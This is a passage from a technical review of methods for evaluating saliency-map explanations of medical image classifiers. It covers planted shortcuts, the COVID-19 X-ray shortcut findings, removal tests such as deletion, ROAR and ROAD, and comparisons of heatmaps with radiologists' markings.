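Real networks usually combine several kinds of evidence, so these scores may not apply to them. But the planted features should have been easy to find, because they were almost the only useful evidence. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers plant a known feature, train a network that has to use it, and check that their method finds it before they apply the method to the real network.

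### A hospital tag in bone X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in medical images and asked whether someone who did not know about them would notice. One network estimated the stage of bone development from X-rays of children's hands. In its training data, every X-ray of a child before puberty carried the tag "MGH", a hospital's initials. The researchers also tried a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

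They confirmed that each network had learned its shortcut by adding the tag to films the network had placed in other classes. They called a network faulty if more than 85 per cent of these films switched to the class that went with the tag, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent did. They then compared maps by SSIM. The results for the hand X-rays with the tag were as follows.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
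|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged film, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged film, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against normal network, both on a film without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

In the first row, where the tag is on the film and the network relies on it, the maps highlight the tag. Guided backpropagation scores highest, even though it failed the randomisation tests.

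The second row shows how often this would be a false alarm, because the maps also highlight the tag when the network makes almost no use of it. With the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps resembled a map of the tag alone more closely (0.76) than the faulty network's did (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the network, but weak evidence of a fault. *Feature salience* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from experiments with watermarks and image lightness. It attributes what explanations highlight to how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is for the task.

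The third row represents a user who does not know about the tag and happens to look at films without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give such a user no clear warning. The scores alone don't establish this, because on the paper's scale a score between 0.2 and 0.4 means two maps are only weakly similar. The faulty network's maps did look different, but there was no tag for them to highlight, and a user who has only the faulty network has nothing to compare them with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. However, its evidence also comes from comparing networks with and without a shortcut, and a hospital rarely has a second network that it knows to be free of the problem.

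All the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A blur has no distinct shape, and a map that highlights the background does not show that the model relies on how sharp the background is.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings for the faulty classifier.

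| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The SmoothGrad maps made people less enthusiastic about the faulty classifier but did not lead them to reject it, and adding a warning did not change their median rating. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept named in advance, such as "tag", so it cannot find a shortcut that nobody has named. The participants were judging a classifier of dog images, and people who read X-rays every day might do better with a saliency map of a hand X-ray.

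### How researchers found the COVID-19 shortcuts

Saliency maps did help to expose a serious fault in 2020, when many groups were reporting networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way. The 408 positive films came from scientific publications and websites, while the more than 112,000 negative films came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the label perfectly.

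The networks did very well on new films from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on films from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines, as GradientSHAP does, and used the COVID-negative training films as baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the diaphragm, the area around the shoulders, the bottom corners of the image and the letters that mark a film's left or right side.

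The researchers then checked these leads with other methods. They trained a generative network to turn negative films into convincing positive ones, and positive films into convincing negative ones. The network changed the brightness of the lungs, as real disease would, but it also often added or removed the side markers and altered the borders of the image.

Finally, they edited films by hand. Swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative film raised the network's odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold for the negative film and lowered them by a factor of more than 200 for the positive one. Of 1,000 random swaps of patches of the same size, only four raised the negative film's odds by more, and none lowered the positive film's odds by more. In another film, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive films. This multiplied the odds by about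 700, and only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

The edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they show directly that the network's output depends on the marker. But editing requires a hypothesis, and the maps helped to supply one. DeGrave and colleagues also had good reasons for suspicion before they made any maps: they knew that the positive and negative films came from different places, and earlier work had found a network that detected pneumonia partly from text on the films. A side marker in the heatmap would have meant less to somebody who believed all the films came from one source.

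Testing at another hospital would not have been enough by itself to rule out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back, about as well at a new hospital as at the old one. If either is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that uses it as a shortcut can still score well at the new one and look better than it is.

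### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

These experiments suggest why maps help most when a user already has a suspicion. The user can then choose films that contain the suspected feature, explain the associated class, and edit the image to rule out a false alarm. Adebayo and colleagues give much the same advice for visible shortcuts. Without a suspicion, the user may never look at the right film, or may see heat on a shoulder and think of a reason for it.

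Some shortcuts also affect the whole film, so a heatmap cannot locate them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one specified shortcut. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 films in a dataset from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method, too, requires somebody to specify the shortcut first.

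Recent medical work tries to reduce that dependence. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) uses correlations between attributions to locate the shortcut a network uses in an image. It was partly a response to evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical image, although experts see no sign of it. Even a perfect map might not help a radiologist in that case, because the highlighted area would look normal. *RoentMod* (2025) instead modifies chest X-rays with a generative model to identify and correct shortcuts, automating the kind of edits that the COVID-19 study made by hand.

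*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses shortcuts that appear in a different place in each image, which makes them easy to miss when viewing one map at a time. It divides the images into segments and tabulates the average saliency of each segment. In tests on ordinary photographs with planted and natural shortcuts, this method revealed the shortcuts even when they appeared in only a small fraction of the images. A similar table for chest X-rays could show that side markers have high saliency across thousands of patients, provided that the segmentation treats the marker as a separate segment.

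## Tests that remove the highlighted pixels

Removal tests work on the network a hospital already has, whereas planting a known feature requires training a special one. If a saliency map has found the pixels that the network uses, removing them should quickly lower the network's output. Removal tests have become a common way to measure faithfulness, but the result depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels.

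### Deletion, insertion and AOPC

The best-known versions come from Petsiuk and colleagues, who published them together with RISE. Their deletion test works as follows.

1. Run the network on the image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Rank the pixels by their scores in the saliency map.
3. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, such as black, and run the network again.
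4. Continue down the ranking until no pixels are left.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If the map is good, the probability falls early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

A related score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is older. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, defined it for $L$ removal steps as

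$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, and averaged it over all the images. For one image, AOPC is the starting output minus the average output along the way. The table shows two invented maps of the same film.

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion area | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
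| Map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Map A does better on both scores. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels in each image with random values. This covers 15.7 per cent of the image, so their score depends only on the highest-ranked squares. They also scored a random ranking for comparison, and plain gradient maps did worse than it on one of their three collections of photographs.

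Petsiuk and colleagues restored pixels onto a blurred copy of the image because, on a plain canvas, a network may classify an oval restored area as a balloon. Blurring makes such errors less likely. When deleting pixels, they set them to zero instead, because a good classifier can often identify what is in a small blurred area from its surroundings. On photographs, RISE beat Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion on both tests. For one network, its deletion area was 0.108, against 0.122 to 0.142 for the others. RISE may have had an advantage in the deletion test because it also sets pixels to zero to build its maps.

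### When the two tests disagree

The deletion test measures whether the highlighted pixels are necessary for the network's output, and the insertion test measures whether they are sufficient. The two tests can favor different maps. For example, the earlier network reports pneumonia if it finds a white patch in either lung. Suppose a film with a patch in each lung is divided into ten regions. Map A ranks the left patch first and the right patch last, while map B ranks an irrelevant region first and the two patches second and third. Map A scores better on insertion because the output rises after one step instead of two. Map B scores much better on deletion because the output falls after three steps, whereas with map A it stays high until the last region is removed.

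Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three published criteria. Two of the criteria are closely related to deletion and insertion but apply to text, and the third checks whether the attributions predict how much the output changes. They conclude that the choice of test needs to be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation, and is not a neutral decision about measurement.

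Scores also depend on how concentrated a map is. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion gives higher scores to maps that mark a few regions sharply, while insertion gives higher scores to more spread-out maps, which include useful secondary information. The paper favours deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts far from it.

The brain tumour study described earlier shows this disagreement in medical imaging. Akter and colleagues found that their extra training raised the insertion area from 0.73 to 0.78, which is better, and the deletion area from 0.36 to 0.41, which is worse. For meningiomas, one of the three tumour types, insertion got worse and deletion got better. The scores are also hard to compare because the maps came from two different networks. A network that stayed confident for longer on damaged images would have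 a larger area on both tests, even if its maps were no better or worse. Removal scores are easiest to interpret when all the maps explain the same network.

### Why the output may fall for the wrong reason

Blacking out the highlighted pixels in a chest X-ray produces an image unlike any in the network's training data. If the pneumonia score then falls, the removed pixels may have contained evidence of pneumonia, or the score may have changed just because the image is unfamiliar.

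Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the useful information was still in the damaged photographs, but the original network could not use it.

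A bad ranking can therefore look good. Hooker and colleagues showed this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy still fell quickly when they did not retrain the model, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the informative features.

### ROAR: remove and retrain

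Hooker and colleagues turned retraining into a general test, called ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute a map for every image in the training and test sets, and replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour. They then train new networks on the altered training images, five for each setting, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. Accuracy should fall more when the map is better.

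"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" ran this test on three large collections of photographs. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than an edge detector or a random ranking, and usually did worse than the random ranking. Averaging over noisy copies with SmoothGrad did not help. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the scores before averaging them did far better than the random ranking.

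This result is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems, because the retrained network can learn to use a substitute for the removed pixels, just as it can when a variable is deleted. Even a faithful map may therefore get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy until all of them are gone, which is why they test several levels of removal.

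The treatment of signs may also have played a part. Squaring the scores of the three basic methods, without averaging, made them perform slightly better than random. Squaring changes a ranking mainly by moving strongly negative pixels from the bottom to the top, so some influential pixels were probably near the bottom of the original rankings.

Smooth maps also seem to score better on ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. With DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did well, and so did the paper's own method after its maps were smoothed. This is probably because a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not the middle of a solid block.

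### ROAD: a less visible fill

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another fault in ROAR. The shape or position of the removed area can reveal the answer. Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, the test paints it grey, and the retrained network learns to classify the picture by the position of the grey area. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

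Rong and colleagues measured how much information the masks leak about the class by training networks on the masks alone. Some reached almost 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. A random mask contains no information about the class, so this leak may help explain why random rankings did so well in ROAR.

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed area harder to spot. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

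$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise, so a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

Rong and colleagues tested the new fill by removing pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first. A method that ranks pixels well should do well in both. They ranked eight methods under each order. With a constant fill and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With the new fill, it was 0.61. The new fill also made retraining largely unnecessary, because the rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 in one order and 0.94 in the other. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the computing time to about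 1 per cent of ROAR's.

The fill also changed which methods ranked best. Rong and colleagues compared four versions of Integrated Gradients by removing the most important pixels first and retraining. The SmoothGrad version came last with the constant fill but first with the new one, while the VarGrad version dropped from second to last. Hooker and colleagues' preference for VarGrad over SmoothGrad may therefore be partly due to their grey fill, although they used larger photographs.

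ROAD has since become a common choice. *H-Sets* (2026), for example, combines it with AOPC because deletion and insertion create artefacts and ROAR requires too much computation. But ROAD scores depend on the shape of the map. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring a map, or spreading its highest values over their surroundings, improved its ROAD score in most comparisons, although neither step adds information about the network. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) responds to the general problem by ranking methods across several test settings instead of one.

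### Four fills on breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, published in September 2026, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen show how much the fill matters on medical images. They tested seven saliency methods on the three-class vision transformer described earlier, using 116 scans. They removed patches in steps of 5 per cent, in four ways. The first two replaced patches with black or white, whose values were far outside the range of the real scans. The third used the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, used no fill and stopped the transformer from taking any information from the patch.

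The table gives the deletion areas for four of the methods and a random ranking. Lower is better.

| Method | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

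Grad-CAM beats the random ranking by 0.176 with attention masking but by only 0.008 with black patches, where their confidence intervals overlap. The network and the maps are the same in both cases, so a researcher who tried only black patches could have concluded that Grad-CAM was useless on this network. HiResCAM scores slightly worse than random with black patches but clearly better with attention masking.

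The scores in the black column are all close to one third. An average over three equally weighted classes would be roughly the same if the output no longer depended on the scan. The black patches may have disrupted the network's predictions so quickly that the order of removal hardly mattered.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the fill, but their deletion scores support a narrower claim. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead with every fill, and the differences between them are too small to mean much. The fill most affects how clearly the test separates a method from chance. Attention masking gives the clearest separation, but it works only on transformers. Filling with the darkest value in the scan does nearly as well, separating Grad-CAM from chance by 0.153, and would work on any network.

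Published rankings are therefore hard to use unless the paper reports the fill and the score that a random pixel ranking gets with it. Without this information, a deletion area of 0.35 could be excellent or no better than chance.

The classifier was right in only 57 per cent of the test cases. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a map should be faithful to a bad network as well as to a good one. That is true, but the scores may not hold for a better network. Samek and colleagues found that AOPC rose with accuracy as they trained a network, and a network's confidence has less room to fall if it starts low.

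### Maps for one class and maps for all classes

The deletion test tracks the probability of one class, which puts plain attention maps at a disadvantage because they are not class-specific. For a malignant scan, such a map may also highlight evidence for "benign". Removing that evidence can raise the probability of "malignant", which worsens the map's score even if the map correctly shows where the network gets its information.

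Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes to make the comparison fairer. This raised its deletion area with attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random ranking's 0.512. The simplest attention map, from the last layer, scored 0.407, so Grad-CAM did better than plain attention only when its maps were specific to a class.

The averaged maps also use the absolute values of the gradients, while the originals keep only positive ones, which could explain some of Grad-CAM's loss. Even so, the two kinds of map need separate comparisons, because in a single table methods would score well mostly for having information about the class.

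### Rankings from other medical studies

*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) compared Grad-CAM with Gradient Attention Rollout on four transformers, using microscope images of blood cells and ultrasound images of the breast. Grad-CAM scored better in ten of the 16 comparisons, Gradient Attention Rollout scored better in five, and one was a tie. These results are more mixed than the paper's claim that Grad-CAM was better on every transformer. On blood cells, for example, the standard vision transformer had a deletion area of 0.60 with Grad-CAM and 0.42 with Gradient Attention Rollout, where lower is better.

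The clearest result was for DINO, a transformer that learned from unlabelled images before its medical training. Grad-CAM had its best scores with this network on both tests and both datasets. This is harder to explain by a network's general tolerance of damage, which would improve one score and worsen the other. But the study gives no scores for random rankings, so it's unclear how far any of the maps were from chance. Poolpol and colleagues describe their two leading methods as consistent with this study, but that is weak support because the study tested only those two methods.

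In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster replacement for occlusion. Their convolutional network examines small tiles cut from microscope slides of prostate cancer biopsies. Occlusion took 26.87 minutes for a slide of 1,499 tiles, while three methods based on feature maps (CAM, Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM) took between 1 and 2.2 minutes. All three did clearly better than occlusion on ROAD.

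Occlusion measures the effect of removing a region, but it loses this removal test because it covers only one region at a time, while ROAD removes up to half the image. Occlusion therefore underrates redundant evidence, such as several groups of cancer cells that are each enough for the diagnosis.

Krebs and colleagues chose HiResCAM, although CAM and Grad-CAM++ did better on ROAD when more of the image was removed. They also considered overlap with pathologists' markings, one pathologist's opinion and similarity to the old occlusion maps. The last criterion is hard to reconcile with the ROAD result, because it favors methods that resemble occlusion, which had just scored worse. The new method is clearly more practical, though, because explaining all 87 biopsies now takes 2 hours instead of 3.3 days.

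### From convolutional networks to transformers

Much of the evidence on saliency methods comes from convolutional networks. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested whether it carries over to transformers by applying 13 methods to one convolutional network and seven transformers of different designs, using 1,000 ordinary photographs. The rankings of the methods had an average correlation of only 0.35 between pairs of networks, and 0.17 between the convolutional network and one of the transformers with a simplified form of attention. Grad-CAM ranked first on the convolutional network and last on that transformer.

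These rankings measure localisation, meaning whether the map's highest-scoring pixel falls in a box around the object. The study's removal scores could not establish which method was most faithful. One of them removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the output falls most for the sets that the map scores highly. All its values were between −0.072 and 0.085, where 1 would be perfect, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). This may be partly because each set contained only 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, and removing so few scattered pixels probably changes the output very little.

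A second score, which removes pixels in larger steps, varied more but was inconsistent. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on the convolutional network and −0.093 on one of the transformers. The differences between methods narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A hospital that replaces a convolutional network with a transformer therefore can't assume its old saliency method is still the best choice. It would need to retest the methods on the new network and compare them with a random ranking.

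## Comparison of heatmaps with experts' markings

Removal tests compare a heatmap with the network's behaviour, but many medical studies instead measure localisation by comparing the heatmap with an expert's outline of the disease. These scores are easy to compute but harder to interpret as evidence about the network.

### Intersection over union and hit rate

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover:

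$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here $A$ is the highlighted region and $B$ is the expert's outline. A perfect match has an IoU of 1. If the highlighted region covers 20 squares of a grid, the outline covers 12 and they share 8, then together they cover 24 squares and the IoU is 8/24, or about 0.33.

Hit rate is less strict. It is the share of maps whose hottest pixel lies inside the expert's outline.

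IoU also depends on the threshold that turns the heatmap into a region. For example, a row of ten pixels might have the heat values 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, with the lesion occupying the two hottest pixels. A threshold of 0.5 selects three pixels, including both lesion pixels, and gives an IoU of 2/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 selects five pixels and reduces the IoU to 2/5.

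| Threshold | Pixels kept | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 |

The same map can therefore score anything from 0.40 to 1.00, though it is a hit in every case. A common way to choose the threshold is Otsu's method, which separates hot pixels from cold ones by maximising $w_0w_1(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2$, where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average heats. In the example, Otsu's method keeps three pixels. Keeping four gives almost as high a value (0.0840 against 0.0855), so a tiny change to the map could lower the IoU from 0.67 to 0.50.

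The same offset in pixels also lowers IoU more when the lesion is small. Two squares 40 pixels wide that are offset by 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically have an IoU of 0.75, while squares 10 pixels wide with the same offset have an IoU of 0.32.

### Seven methods against radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared saliency maps with a human benchmark. They trained networks on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and tested them on 668 other X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on the test X-rays as the reference. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The human benchmark was how closely these three matched the reference. Radiologists often disagree about where a finding ends, and even the three radiologists'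 best average IoU, for an enlarged heart, was 0.720.

The seven methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet was generally the best combination. The table compares this combination with the benchmark radiologists, using numbers from the July 2022 version of the preprint.

| | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten findings | 26.6% worse | 29.4% worse |
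| Lung lesions, the largest gap | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM beat the radiologists' IoU on atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and on consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), where its score was 56.1 per cent higher. Its hit rate was not significantly higher on either. This may be because the radiologists agreed on the location but drew the edges differently, which would have lowered their IoU.

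The design of the comparison favored Grad-CAM in some ways. It used only films on which the network had correctly detected the finding, although the benchmark radiologists had also been told which findings were present. On the full test set, Grad-CAM had a significantly lower IoU on seven findings instead of five. Saporta and colleagues also averaged the maps of several networks. A single network, which takes less compute to run, had a lower IoU on all ten findings.

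Accurate classification did not guarantee good localisation. The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and chest tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969, which means it had a 96.9% chance of scoring a random film with a device higher than a random film without one. But Grad-CAM's IoU for these devices was 0.163, and its hit rate was 0.357, compared with above 0.9 for the radiologists.

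The network may have recognised patients with devices by other signs, but the coarse grid may also explain much of the gap. Saporta and colleagues report that a Grad-CAM map has 14 by 14 cells, so on a film 35 centimetres wide each cell is 2.5 centimetres across. Even a map that coloured exactly the cells crossed by a catheter 2 millimetres wide would have an IoU of about 0.08. Its hottest point could easily miss the catheter too.

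The other results fit this explanation. Localisation was worse for small findings and for long or irregular ones. The preprint also reports that the gap in hit rate was larger for findings with several separate parts, but the abstract of the journal version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), mentions only size and shape.

IoU also rose with the network's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. Saporta and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction. However, part of this correlation may come from their scoring method. In their analysis of the full test set, a map has no highlighted region if the network's probability is low, so its IoU is 0 on any film with the finding.

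The gap between heatmaps and radiologists has not closed since. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, November 2026) used 520 findings from the same benchmark. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 on a DenseNet and 0.381 on a vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. The results varied widely by finding and hospital. On the DenseNet, the hit rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the American hospital that supplied the training data, but 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining in X-rays from Vietnam.

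### Eight methods and four criteria

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, a 2020 preprint by Arun, Gaw and colleagues, tested saliency maps for localisation, response to random weights, repeatability (whether two networks of the same design give similar maps) and reproducibility (whether two networks of different designs do). The researchers used two public collections of X-rays, one with outlines of collapsed lungs and the other with boxes around pneumonia.

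The area under the precision-recall curve measures localisation without relying on a single threshold for which pixels count as highlighted. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the expert's marking, and recall is the share of the marking that the map highlights. The curve shows how the two change as the threshold falls, and a perfect map has an area of 1.

The simplest comparison used no network. The average of all the experts' markings from the training and validation films served as the "heatmap" for every patient. It scored 0.142 for collapsed lungs and 0.465 for pneumonia. Of the eight saliency methods, only XRAI did significantly better, with 0.224 and 0.519. XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients and highlights whole regions instead of single pixels.

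The table shows the pneumonia results. For repeatability and reproducibility, a method passed if the structural similarity (SSIM) between the two networks' maps exceeded 0.5.

| Method | Better than the average marking | Responds to random weights | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No | Yes | No | No |
| SmoothGrad | No | Yes | No | No |
| Integrated Gradients | No | No | No | No |
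| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | No | Yes | No | No |
| Guided backpropagation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| XRAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

For both pneumonia and collapsed lungs, every method failed at least one criterion. XRAI localised pneumonia best, but its maps changed too little when the researchers replaced all the network's weights with random numbers. SmoothGrad's maps matched the boxes marking pneumonia better with the random weights than with the trained ones.

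The last two criteria are harder to interpret. Two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, so faithful maps of them should differ. The limit of 0.5 is just the midpoint of the scale, and smooth maps probably reach it more easily than speckled ones.

Arun and colleagues also trained networks to locate disease directly. A segmentation network scored 0.404 for collapsed lungs, and a detection network, which draws boxes, scored 0.596 for pneumonia. Both did significantly better than every saliency method. They therefore advise training a detection or segmentation network when the user wants to know the location.

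Detection networks are better suited to locating disease than classifier heatmaps. A detection network learns from thousands of examples of where the disease is, and its training penalises it for marking the wrong place. A classifier learns only whether the disease is present, so nothing in its training rewards a well-placed heatmap. However, experts have to mark the detection network's training films, which is slow and expensive. A separate detection network also can't explain the classifier's diagnosis. It can show a doctor where the collapsed lung is, but the classifier may have based its diagnosis on a chest tube.

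### Transformers

Several newer studies report better localisation from transformers. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) presents a network for scans made of many slices. One transformer analyses each slice, and a second combines the slices. Multiplying the attention weights of the two gives a map of the whole scan. The researchers compared these maps with Grad-CAM maps from a 3D convolutional network. A radiologist rated 50 maps per method for each of three kinds of scan, without knowing which network had produced each map.

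| Scan | Right slice, transformer | Right slice, convolutional | Centre of lesion, transformer | Centre of lesion, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 40 | 23 | 26 | 0 |
| Chest CT | 49 | 14 | 28 | 0 |
| Knee MRI | 47 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The transformer's maps were much better than the convolutional network's at finding the right slice, with 136 of 150 correct against 37. They were much less reliable within the slice, especially for torn cartilage in the knee. Müller-Franzes and colleagues acknowledge that one radiologist's judgement is subjective and that they did not measure IoU. Because the comparison changed both the network and the saliency method, it is unclear which made the difference. On knee scans the convolutional network was a much weaker classifier, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.85, and may not have learned what a tear looks like.

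Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, avoided this problem by applying three methods to the same transformers: Grad-CAM, last-layer attention maps and the Chefer method, which passes gradients and relevance back through all the layers. Medical experts drew boxes on 50 images from each of four collections. Grad-CAM generally did worst. On bone X-rays, for example, one transformer's hit rate was 0.56 with Grad-CAM and 0.94 with either of the other methods, and the Chefer method had the highest IoU. In the removal tests on breast MRI described earlier, Grad-CAM had done better than plain attention maps. The networks and images differed, but a method's rank for localisation clearly can't be taken as its rank for faithfulness.

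The same study shows that a high hit rate can be misleading. Its highest hit rate for inflammation of the oesophagus, 0.98, came from the attention maps of the least accurate transformer, which classified 69 per cent of the images correctly. The transformers with about 85 per cent accuracy had hit rates between 0.82 and 0.96. Chung and colleagues point out that the boxes in this collection are large, which inflates the scores. If a box covers 80 per cent of an image, a randomly chosen pixel will fall inside it 80 per cent of the time.

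IoU, by contrast, can understate how well a heatmap locates a small lesion. Chung and colleagues kept the hottest 5 per cent of pixels and drew the tightest box around them. For a tumour that fills 1 per cent of the image, this rule limits the IoU to 0.2 even if the map is perfectly centred. This may partly explain why no method scored above 0.08 on breast tumours, although the best hit rate on them was 0.52. IoU values from studies with different rules therefore aren't directly comparable.

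### Vision-language models

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested whether heatmaps from vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, match radiologists' markings on chest X-rays. On 643 outlined findings from the collection that Saporta and colleagues released, no method put more than 22 per cent of its heat inside the outlines.

Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast this with two ordinary X-ray classifiers, which they say passed the same tests. The scores separate the two groups less clearly. One classifier had a hit rate of 37.5 per cent with Grad-CAM, with 20.9 per cent of the heat inside the outlines. A fine-tuned version of MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, had a hit rate of 39.7 per cent, with 17.6 per cent of the heat inside.

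Their occlusion experiment is more informative. They made occlusion maps for films from another collection, as a second indication of what the model depended on, and measured how much of each map lay inside the radiologists' boxes.

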